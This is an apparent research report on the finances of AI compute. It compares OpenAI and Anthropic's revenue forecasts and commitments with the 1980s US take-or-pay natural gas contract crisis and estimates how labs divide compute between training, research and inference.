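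Nvidia may have helped fill a gap at Abilene in the same way. Rallies' *Oracle Shelves Abilene AI Data Center Expansion, Nvidia Posts $150 Million Deposit* reports that Oracle dropped a tentative expansion of the campus and that Nvidia paid a deposit to secure the space for Meta. This is weak evidence because the article confuses the size of the campus with that of Oracle's whole 4.5 GW agreement.

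All of these transfers happened while compute was scarce. If several large customers left at once because their own sales had fallen, suppliers would have trouble replacing them. Nvidia's promises would help for a while, but Nvidia would also be losing chip sales. So one company's change of plan affects total compute much less than it affects a lab's own compute, but a general fall in demand would reduce both.

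### What could have warned a forecaster?

| Deal | What made a change possible | Warning sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | There was no final contract | Talks ran far past the expected few weeks | $30 billion in place of up to $100 billion |
| Microsoft's contract with Oracle | The term ended | The chips were several years old | Microsoft did not renew |
| Microsoft's leases in 2025 | Some agreements expired | OpenAI could use other suppliers | Microsoft gave up sites, then went looking for capacity |
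| Anthropic's lease from SpaceX | Either side can give 90 days' notice | None yet | The deals grew |

The lack of a final contract was the clearest warning that Nvidia might invest less than $100 billion in OpenAI. By early December 2025, public information showed that the companies had missed their own timetable and that Nvidia had left the deal out of its sales forecast. A forecaster could have lowered the expected investment well before Huang backed away from the $100 billion figure.

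The age of the chips helps predict whether a particular tenant will renew, but it is less useful for predicting whether the chips will sit idle, given the prices Oracle reports for old hardware. Many chip leases signed in 2026 will end around 2031, so forecasts for later years should not assume that the same lab will keep the same machines.

A short notice period shows that a company could leave quickly, not that it wants to. Anthropic and SpaceX could have ended their contract at almost any time since the summer, but they expanded their business together. A company also needs a reason to leave, usually a better alternative. For example, Microsoft could get newer chips, and OpenAI could raise money from Amazon and SoftBank. Outsiders often learn about such alternatives too late to use them in a forecast.

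No company clearly broke a binding contract in any of the three deals that ended or shrank, and the paying companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, had plenty of money. These cases therefore provide little evidence of what a lab would do if it could not afford a take-or-pay contract such as Anthropic's with Amazon.

These deals cannot give a failure rate either, because this section includes only deals in which something changed or easily could. Three exits would be 30% of 10 comparable deals but only 3% of 100. Publicity also distorts the count, because the collapse of a $100 billion plan makes headlines, while an ordinary renewal rarely does and small agreements can expire without anyone outside the companies noticing.

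To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to list every deal announced in some period, follow all of them, including the uneventful ones, and separate contracts that suppliers have fulfilled from those not yet due. Suppose a list has 50 contracts, of which 10 have reached their delivery date, and two of those fell through. Dividing by all 50 gives a failure rate of 4%, but the rate among the 10 that have come due is 20%.

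## American gas contracts of the 1980s: take-or-pay when demand fell

Between 1977 and 1982, many American pipeline companies signed long take-or-pay contracts that promised natural gas producers large minimum payments. Demand then fell, which tested thousands of these contracts at once, and the companies spent the rest of the decade trying to escape the payments. No large take-or-pay contract for AI compute has yet been tested by a fall in demand.

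A pipeline company at that time bought gas from producers at the well, carried it to other states and resold it, mostly to local utilities. Like an AI lab today, it had long-term obligations to its suppliers, while some of its largest customers could leave quickly, in this case by switching to oil.

### Why the pipelines signed

The contracts grew out of a gas shortage. Until 1978 the federal government capped the price of gas that crossed state lines but not of gas sold within the state that produced it, so producers preferred to sell new gas in-state. GAO's *Information On Contracts Between Natural Gas Producers And Pipeline Companies* (1983), a report by the agency that conducts audits for Congress, describes the resulting shortage: five interstate pipelines began cutting deliveries to customers with firm contracts in November 1970, and gas shortages idled an estimated 1.2 million workers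 in February 1977.

The pipelines needed more gas but could not legally offer a higher price, so they competed on other terms, especially the minimum quantity they promised to pay for. In contracts signed before 1973, pipelines had to take or pay for an average of 78% of the agreed quantity. In later contracts the average rose to about 90%, before falling to 79% in those signed in 1980. The 78% figure is probably too high because of how government statisticians classified older contracts, which would make the real increase larger.

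Many contracts ran for 20 years or more. Regulators wanted proof of long-term supplies before they let a pipeline expand, and the investors who bought its bonds wanted the same proof. Lenders to data center developers want long leases from labs for the same reason.

Until the early 1980s, interstate pipelines took practically all the gas they had contracted to buy, according to *Gas Inventory Charges* (1990), so the minimums seemed harmless. A company that expects to use 100% of what it contracted for doesn't expect a 90% minimum to cost it anything. Anthropic's minimum payments also look harmless while its customers want more compute than it has.

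### How much did the price caps matter?

If price caps had caused the minimums, we could learn little about AI from the gas case, because AI has no such caps. *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts* (1985), by Scott Masten and Keith Crocker, examines this question and treats the minimum as a penalty for refusing delivery. If a pipeline has agreed to pay $3 for a unit of gas that the producer could otherwise sell for $1, a refusal costs the producer $2. If the pipeline has to pay that $2, it will refuse only when the gas is worth less to it than the $1 another buyer would pay. The penalty should be larger when the producer would have more trouble finding another buyer.

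Real contracts fit this theory. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, report that minimums were lower in gas fields where more pipelines competed to buy. They estimate that price regulation raised the average minimum by six percentage points, or by nine in a later paper. That could explain much of the rise during the shortage, but it leaves most of the minimum unexplained. Hubbard and Weiner, in *Regulation and long-term contracting in US natural gas markets*, also conclude from a model that take-or-pay terms are likely with or without regulation.

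Regulation did more damage through the prices in the contracts. A 1978 law kept low price caps on old gas, allowed much higher prices for new gas and removed the caps on some expensive kinds. In 1981 some old gas sold for $0.20 per million British thermal units (Btu), a measure of heat, while some high-cost gas sold for $8.50. Pipelines charged their customers the average cost. A pipeline that bought 80% of its gas at $1 and 20% at $7 could sell all of it for $2.20 plus transport, even if no customer would have paid $7 for the newest gas. Likewise, a lab that covers its losses with investors' money can pay more for compute than its revenue from customers would support.

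Pipelines also had little reason to bargain hard. According to a 1987 opinion by the federal appeals court in Washington, published by Justia, pipelines expected to pass high costs on to customers who had no other supplier, and regulators did not let them profit from buying gas cheaply. A lab keeps whatever it saves on compute, so it has more reason to negotiate carefully.

### When demand fell

The higher prices led producers to supply more gas, and by 1982 supply exceeded demand. Warm winters, a recession and cheaper oil then reduced demand, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989), a petition to the Supreme Court. Pipelines began to build up take-or-pay exposure, meaning claims against them for gas they had not taken.

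The later figures in the table come from two reports in Oil & Gas Journal, a trade publication. *FERC to Keep Crediting Plan for Interstates* gives estimates from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate pipelines. *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* (1990) covers a survey by the pipelines' trade association.

| Date | Unresolved exposure | Who estimated it |
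|---|---|---|
| End of 1983 | More than $5 billion | FERC |
| 1986 | $10.7 billion | FERC |
| March 31, 1989 | $2.4 billion | FERC |
| September 30, 1989 | $2.3 billion | Trade association |

These are outstanding balances. New claims kept arising while the companies settled old ones, so the total over the decade was much larger.

Many contracts also prevented the price from falling with the market. GAO cites a study in which half of the older gas with terms for deregulation had a minimum price. Even among newer wells with such terms, only 19% of the gas was covered by a clause that let the pipeline offer less if it could not sell the gas at the contract price. In 1986 FERC estimated that pipelines were paying about $2.50 per thousand cubic feet, while gas for immediate delivery cost less than $2. The court calculated that the difference could amount to $3.5 billion a year. The gap between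 contract and market prices was wider, because pipelines lowered the average price they paid by refusing some of the most expensive gas.

When GAO wrote its report in early 1983, the main worry was that contracts would push gas prices up once many of the price caps expired in 1985. The report included a government forecast that the 1985 wellhead price would average $3.62 per million Btu, in 1980 dollars. The actual average in March 1986 was $2.16 per thousand cubic feet (roughly the same amount of gas). That was 40% lower, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. Some observers had told GAO that producers and pipelines would rewrite their contracts before they priced themselves out of the market. Their prediction was more accurate than the assumption that the contracts would operate as written.

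### Victories in court, discounts in settlements

Producers sued and won most of the disputes, according to *The Take-or-Pay Wars* (Medina, 1991). Medina represented producers, but the essay also lists cases they lost. Courts almost always rejected the argument that a collapse in prices had made a contract impracticable or unfair. One pipeline company relied on a clause that let it disconnect uneconomical wells, but the court decided that the clause covered wells that produced too little gas, not wells whose gas had become too expensive.

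Producers nevertheless accepted far less than they claimed. By the end of 1989, settlements had removed $16 billion of existing liabilities and $28 billion of future ones, according to the Justice Department. Pipelines paid about $8.6 billion to settle these liabilities, an average of 18.6 cents per dollar according to the petition, or closer to 20 cents based on the rounded totals.

The producers lost less than that figure suggests, because they still had the gas. Suppose a pipeline refuses 100 units at a contract price of $5 each, leaving the producer with a claim of $500. The producer settles for 18.6%, or $93, and sells the gas to someone else at $2 a unit. It receives $293, or 59% of the original $500.

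Producers also had to consider what would happen if a pipeline tried to pay in full. FERC feared that adding the cost to gas prices would drive away more customers, which would have left the pipeline with even more gas it couldn't sell. *Resolving take-or-pay liabilities*, a discussion paper from the period, finds considerable evidence that companies resolved many disputes by voluntarily renegotiating.

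But a fall in demand doesn't always lead to widespread renegotiation. Crocker and Masten describe the economist Paul Joskow's research on long-term coal contracts in the early 1980s, when demand for coal also dropped and market prices fell well below contract prices. Some buyers and sellers renegotiated, but most agreements remained intact, perhaps because buyers feared lawsuits.

### Orders 436 and 500

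Federal policy made the pipelines' problem worse before it helped them. Pipelines had protected themselves with "minimum bills", which made local utilities pay part of a pipeline's costs even if they bought no gas. In 1984 FERC ordered pipelines to remove the cost of gas from these bills because it thought the bills stifled competition. Pipelines still had to pay producers for a minimum amount of gas, but could no longer charge utilities for gas they didn't buy.

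FERC issued Order 436 on October 9, 1985 (Griggs, 1986, *Restructuring the Natural Gas Industry*). It offered pipelines a general permit to carry gas for others if they stopped refusing to carry gas that competed with their own. Utilities could then buy cheaper gas directly from producers and pay the pipeline only for transport. This benefited consumers but left pipelines with more unsold gas. In 1987 the appeals court upheld most of the order but told FERC to deal with the take-or-pay claims or explain why it would not.

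FERC responded on August 7, 1987, with Order 500, which gave pipelines a bargaining tool known as crediting. If a producer wanted a pipeline to carry its gas to another buyer, the pipeline could usually insist that the producer subtract that quantity from its take-or-pay claim. A producer that had a claim for 100 units and shipped 60 to another buyer would then have a claim for 40.

The order also divided the cost of settlements. A pipeline that absorbed 25% to 50% of the cost could bill its customers directly for an equal amount and try to recover the rest through a surcharge on gas sales and transport. Political Capitalism's *Enron Ascending* notes that pipelines could recover up to 75% of costs they had prudently incurred. Of the $8.6 billion paid by the end of 1989, pipelines absorbed $3.4 billion, billed customers directly for another $3.4 billion and sought to recover the remaining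 amount, about $1.8 billion, through surcharges.

FERC based the direct bills on how much each customer had reduced its purchases. For customers of one large company, Tennessee Gas Pipeline, it compared purchases in 1983–1986 with those in 1981–1982. In December 1989 the appeals court ruled this method illegal because customers were paying for past decisions that they could no longer change. The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene, so the division of costs was still in doubt when it published these figures. Natural Gas Pipeline Company of America asked to pass on about $1.2 billion and settled for $583 million plus interest, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NGPC TOP Accord Approaches $600 Million* (1991).

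FERC encouraged companies to buy their way out of the contracts, as its staff explain in a transcript published by FERC (2020), but it never canceled them. Pipelines wanted FERC to change the terms itself, but it refused, and the appeals court accepted its reasons in 1990, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Court Upholds Most Order 500 Changes* (1990).

### From gas to compute

A lab that regretted a take-or-pay contract would probably lose in court too, unless the contract gave it a specific way out. But a supplier would often do better to accept less than it was owed, because bankrupting its largest customer would leave it with only a share of the lab's remaining assets, plus chips to rent out in a weak market.

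Renegotiation can help both sides even when the lab is able to pay. Suppose a lab owes $12 billion for a gigawatt of compute over a year, but the compute is worth only $5 billion to the lab and another customer would pay $9 billion for it. If the supplier releases the lab for $5 billion and rents the chips to the other customer, the supplier receives $14 billion instead of $12 billion, and the lab loses $5 billion instead of $7 billion. But in a general slump, the other customer might offer only $4 billion, less than the compute is worth to the lab. Moving the chips would gain nothing, so the lab would probably keep them and ask for a lower price.

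The 18.6 cents is a poor estimate of what suppliers would accept from a lab, and is probably too low. Crediting gave pipelines leverage because they controlled the route to other buyers, and regulators let them pass on more than half the cost. But a cloud company can rent the same chips to a competitor without the lab's permission, and a lab can't bill customers for leaving.

The short life of chips gives suppliers a reason to compromise. Gas left underground can be sold later, and pipelines usually had five years to collect gas they had paid for but not taken, whereas an unused hour of computing is lost. The gas disputes also lasted longer than the five-year term of many chip leases, so a cloud company that fought for as long would be arguing over obsolete machines. Oracle's customers have recently paid more to renew contracts for old chips, but they did so during a shortage. Suppliers that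 own shares in a lab have a further reason to compromise.

Thousands of gas producers sold to more than 100 pipelines, and FERC had about 20,000 interstate contracts on file, whereas a few labs account for most of the largest compute contracts. With so few buyers, the labs could renegotiate much faster than the pipelines did, but a supplier that lost one of them would have trouble finding another customer of that size.

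Equipment can stay in use even after its owner fails. The owner of the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which made gas from coal, defaulted in 1985 after gas prices dropped. The Department of Energy, which had guaranteed $1.5 billion of loans, took over the plant's operation. It sold the plant in 1988 for $85 million plus a share of future revenue, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. DOE, Others Agree to Settle Syngas Dispute* (1994). The original backers lost heavily, but the plant kept running. This is only one plant, and the government had its own reasons to keep it open.

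Data center owners would have even more reason than gas producers to keep selling if demand fell. Epoch AI estimates running costs at about $0.9 billion per gigawatt a year, so rent could fall by about 90% from Amodei's price before an owner would save money by switching the machines off. Chips also lose value while idle, which gives their owner less reason than a gas producer to hold out for better prices. This applies only to chips that someone has already bought, and no one has yet bought the chips for much of the capacity in AI contracts.

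Gas contracts began to change before the worst of the crisis. By early 1983, three years before the highest exposure in the table, GAO had found that new contracts were shorter, most often 15 years, and that pipelines were getting lower minimums and more exit rights. After the surplus of 1982, short-term sales became standard, according to Medina. In newer long-term contracts, a pipeline that took too little gas risked losing the contract but did not have to pay for the shortfall. Part of the early change had a harmless cause, since the 1978 law let pipelines compete more on price. Even so, if cloud companies started offering labs shorter terms and easier exits, a forecaster should be less confident that labs will pay in full under the older contracts.

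## Revenue forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic, and what happened

The gas pipelines got into trouble because their customers bought less gas than the pipelines had planned for. Labs face the same risk. If sales don't grow as planned and investors don't cover the difference, labs can't pay for the compute they have promised to buy. Until the summer of 2026, forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue were mostly too low. That autumn, OpenAI fell well short of its own target.

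### Growth since 2025

The table shows the two companies' run rates. Anthropic (2025) published its August 2025 figure, and Willison (2026) quotes its figure for the end of that year. OpenAI's year-end figure comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives OpenAI's August figures and Anthropic's July 2026 figure. The autumn 2026 figures come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

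| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Over $5 billion | $13 billion |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Over $20 billion |
| July–August 2026 | About $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | Probably about $50 billion |
| End of November 2026 | Not published | About $50 billion |

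You and Bye add the two companies' revenue together so that customers who switch from one to the other don't distort the trend. Combined run-rate revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and was about $131 billion by the end of October.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Nobody published the first two forecasts in the next table, which are extrapolations that assume the previous year's growth rate would continue. Anthropic gave investors the next two, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The fifth extends an estimate by the financial blog ZeroHedge, which appears in 赵's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*. The last follows from the Journal's report that OpenAI's run rate was about 20% below internal expectations.

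| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate triples again in 2025 | About $21 billion at year-end | About $30 billion | 30% too low |
| Combined run rate quadruples again in 2026 | About $75 billion by the end of August | About $105 billion | 29% too low |
| Anthropic's second-quarter revenue in 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% too low |
| Anthropic's run rate at the end of July 2026 | Over $50 billion | About $65 billion | Up to 23% too low |
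| Anthropic's run rate grows 6.6% a month after July | About $79 billion at the end of October | About $81 billion | 3% too low |
| OpenAI's run rate at the end of November 2026 | About $62 billion | About $50 billion | 25% too high |

Both extrapolations were too low because growth sped up two years in a row. You and Bye call the 2026 acceleration "simply astonishing", since companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger.

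Anthropic's forecasts were closer, but they were much easier to make. The second quarter was about two-thirds over when The Next Web reported the $10.9 billion figure. Anthropic's run rate had already passed $47 billion in early May, so "over $50 billion" by the end of July was closer to a minimum than a central estimate. A company preparing to sell shares also has good reason to give investors forecasts it can beat.

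Dario Amodei made a bolder prediction in December 2025. According to Fortune (2026), he called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. OpenAI was still ahead in the first quarter of 2026, with revenue of about $5.7 billion, according to the investor newsletter Augment Pulse, against Anthropic's $4.7 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, while OpenAI's would have been only about $12.5 billion even if its September run rate had applied to the whole quarter. Amodei was right, although some of Anthropic's lead comes from a difference in accounting.

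These errors affect compute directly. Anthropic sold more than it had planned for and had to buy expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. OpenAI's error is the more dangerous kind for a company with large commitments. To earn the $350 billion it forecast in July for 2030, OpenAI would have to grow about 70% a year from its November run rate.

### One month scaled up to a year

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and one month of subscription fees by 12, then adding the results, according to Ehsan. OpenAI also combines subscriptions with a projection based on recent usage, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Both methods assume that the latest month is typical.

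Unusual spending by one customer can therefore change the run rate a lot. An AI consultant said that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). If that is true and all the spending fell within one 28-day window, it would have added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run rate, although the customer presumably didn't intend to spend that much again. The run rate can also include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. Anthropic estimates that such customers provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

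Quarterly revenue is more reliable, but it can hide a recent slowdown. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, equivalent to about 14% a month, but much of that increase came from growth before the end of June.

Comparing the run rate with quarterly revenue gives a better estimate of growth within the quarter. If sales grow 30% a month, the last month's sales multiplied by 12 are 27% higher than the quarter's sales multiplied by four, but only about 5% higher if sales grow 5% a month. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, and its run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion, or 5% more, so its sales were probably growing only about 5% a month. ZeroHedge used the July run rate instead and got a similar range, 3.4% to 6.6%.

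### Why OpenAI had run rates of $70 billion and $50 billion

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. The reported figure dropped to $50 billion in October, although sales had not fallen. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that someone had adjusted the first figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's.

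The difference comes from sales through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense (gross counting). For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the $80 it receives (net counting). American accounting rules allow both methods, and which one applies depends on the company's role in the sale, including whether it controls the relationship with the customer.

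OpenAI's $70 billion, counted gross, was almost equal to Anthropic's $71 billion at the end of September. The usual figures, $50 billion and $71 billion, make Anthropic look over 40% larger. The $105 billion and $131 billion totals mix gross and net figures, so they understate what customers spend on the two labs' models.

Gross revenue is better for measuring demand because it includes everything customers pay, but net revenue is better for judging whether a lab can meet its commitments. OpenAI's partners keep the extra $20 billion, so OpenAI can't spend it on compute. Anthropic likewise has to subtract its partners' share from its revenue.

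### Signs of slowing

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mostly on competition, saying users disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Some people also claim that customers use less AI in the third quarter. Lower prices seem to have had only a small effect. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them revenue would have grown 52%.

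Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. The first evidence supports this, as Anthropic's run rate rose about 14% in October, but the company still warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply. 赵 reports that the market expected a run rate of over $100 billion by the end of the year, which would require Anthropic to grow about 11% a month in November and December.

OpenAI's position is weaker. Its revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, but its run rate then stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Landymore reports that insiders blame customers who have not increased their spending. Forlini adds that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly responsible. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing", that its advertising business was expanding and that its run rate from enterprise customers had doubled in the third quarter. These statements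 are consistent with the report of a flat autumn, because the enterprise figure covers an earlier period and growth in advertising could have offset lost revenue elsewhere.

Some of OpenAI's lost growth probably went to competitors. While OpenAI's run rate was flat in October, Anthropic's rose by $10 billion, so their combined run rate grew about 8%. That is slower than the 17% a month they averaged from January to August, or the 12% a month that quadruples revenue in a year. Growth of 8% a month would still multiply revenue by 2.6 in a year, but one month is too short to establish a new trend.

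Investors can pay for compute that sales don't cover, but OpenAI is also finding it harder to raise money. It expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned, and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. A source told Fortune that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At the 2026 rate this would last almost three years, but OpenAI plans to increase its compute spending every year.

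Doubts about a lab's sales can quickly lower its suppliers' share prices. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on December 4, the day Forlini's article appeared, although turmoil at Nvidia was also hurting AI stocks. A lasting fall makes it more expensive for a supplier to raise money for the data centers it has promised to build.

### Customers can leave, but Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic buys compute under multi-year contracts and sells much of it by the token, a small unit of text. Usage fees provided 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn points out that many of the customers paying these fees can leave at short notice. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

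Little of Anthropic's revenue is contractual, judging by its remaining performance obligations (RPO). These consist of payments for services not yet delivered plus other amounts that customers can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Anthropic's RPO rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. The September figure equals about 11 weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate, and about a fifth of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes over the following 12 months.

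Anthropic offers lower token prices to customers who accept multi-year minimums, but its RPO grew only 28% in the third quarter while revenue grew 47%. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advises buyers to resist long-term contracts and notes that some organizations have already cut back because of the cost. Palazzolo's *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* reports many accounts of large customers renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers. Renegotiation doesn't always mean lower spending, since a customer might accept a larger minimum in return for a discount.

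Anthropic's customer base gives it some protection. The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter, so its dependence on them is falling. But having many customers doesn't help if a cheaper competitor attracts a lot of them at once. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and customers who increased their usage that quickly could also reduce it quickly.

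### How much growth would cover the commitments?

Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). One scenario for the revenue it would need starts from third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and assumes steady growth over the 17 quarters from October 2026 to December 2030. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. If that share stays the same, it needs total revenue of $451.6 billion ÷ 0.58, or about $780 billion, over those quarters.

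| Assumption | Total revenue needed | Growth per year | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue goes to the signed commitments | $450 billion | 21% | $140 billion |
| 58% of revenue goes to the signed commitments | $780 billion | 48% | $310 billion |
| 58% goes to compute, and Anthropic buys twice as much | $1.55 trillion | 87% | $780 billion |

The first row is a minimum, because Anthropic also has to pay its staff and its cloud partners' share of sales. The second row is a reasonable estimate for the contracts signed by November 2026. It requires Anthropic to grow about as much each year as it did in the third quarter alone. The third row is more realistic if Anthropic keeps signing contracts, although it could stop if sales are lower than expected.

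Growth doesn't have to be steady. If revenue doubled in the first year and grew 50%, 30% and 20% in the next three, the total would be about $900 billion, more than enough for the second row. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the total would be only $288 billion, and Anthropic could not cover the commitments even if it spent all of that revenue on them.

With 48% growth, 58% of revenue would provide about $51 billion in the first 12 months, $20 billion less than Anthropic owes for that period. If the remaining payments were spread evenly through 2030, the cumulative shortfall would peak at about $71 billion in the middle of 2029. Anthropic could cover that with its $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, so it can meet its payments through a slow year or two, but not through several years without growth.

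### Will revenue keep growing?

The main argument for continued growth is that better models create new uses. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to cause a jump in spending, as ChatGPT had earlier. Each jump may follow an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Total revenue can keep rising quickly if a new curve begins before the last one flattens. Agents that manage large projects or automate office work outside programming could start the next curve.

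Revenue could also grow for some time without better models, because many people and companies have not yet adopted the existing ones. Sevilla and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that advertising could add $2–15 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue even if the company gained no users.

Skeptics expect the market to saturate. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in a year, and that mature ones grow 20–30% a year. If the labs kept tripling their revenue every year, it would equal the current world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

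Falling prices are another reason for doubt. If the price of a token halves, customers have to use twice as many tokens for revenue to stay the same. 赵 cites an index showing Anthropic's token prices at a record low, and data from the payments company Ramp suggesting that AI usage was rising while spending was flat at best. Cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run, were taking a larger share. Sacra gives the example of Cursor, which built its coding model on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

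At Anthropic, extra usage has so far outweighed lower prices. Its price cuts cost it only about 3% of potential revenue in the third quarter, and its run rate jumped in October. Ramp's data may not represent the largest customers, who matter most to Anthropic. But open models limit what labs can charge for ordinary tasks, so labs' revenue increasingly depends on tasks that only the best models can do.

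That dependence creates a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for compute, which helps produce better models. Suppose a lab spends 58 cents of each extra dollar of revenue on compute, and each extra dollar of compute eventually brings in one dollar of revenue. An extra $1 billion of sales then leads to another $580 million, then $336 million, and so on, for a total of about $2.4 billion including the first $1 billion. If each extra dollar of compute brought in more than $1.72, every round would be larger than the last. Nobody outside the labs knows the return on an extra dollar of compute, and the average return is a poor guide to it.

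The loop makes forecasting harder, because an early surprise in sales can lead to more surprises in the same direction. It also has to work quickly, because a lab that skips a round of spending may soon have an outdated product. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before it released GPT-5, then earned about $2 billion of gross profit during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. Long contracts reduce the risk of falling behind when sales drop, because a lab that can still pay keeps its compute and can use the spare capacity for research.

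If models keep improving until August 2027 and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by then, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if progress stops at that point. To get there from $131 billion at the end of October 2026, the two labs would have to grow almost 9% a month, slightly faster than they did in October.

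## What the labs' compute was used for

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, but the final training runs for the models it released cost only about $500 million. The rest paid for other research and for running models. A compute contract doesn't normally specify how the lab will use the chips, so a forecaster has to rely on how labs have divided their compute in the past.

### OpenAI's compute bill in 2024

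Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI's costs for the year were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, which brought R&D to $5 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, R&D would come to $7 billion.

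For the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025, because models come out some time after training. GPT-4.5, the largest, probably accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Near the middle of those ranges, 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.10 per chip per hour would cost about $390 million.

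The split between R&D and inference is uncertain. The newsletter writer Edward Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, reports leaked documents that put OpenAI's 2024 inference spending on Microsoft's cloud at $3.77 billion, twice the figure Epoch AI used. If OpenAI's total was still $6.8 billion, R&D was about $3 billion, or 45% of the total instead of 74%. Final training runs would then be 16% of R&D instead of 10%, but a small part of total spending under either estimate. The documents may be incomplete, because they imply revenue a third lower than other reports do. They may also define inference differently from Epoch AI.

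### Smaller labs, and OpenAI a year later

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used those disclosures to check whether OpenAI was unusual. They estimated the cost of each final run from the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs:

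cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For example, at 25% utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second takes about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.2 million.

The table combines their results with other Epoch AI estimates. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the last column covers 12 months of spending, starting in the second half of 2024.

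| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About $7 billion | 55% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

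A company that follows the leaders can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its R&D budget on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and without them it falls to 12.2%, close to the other two.

These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Experiments fail, wait for one another and need debugging, so they leave chips idle more often than a well-prepared final run does.

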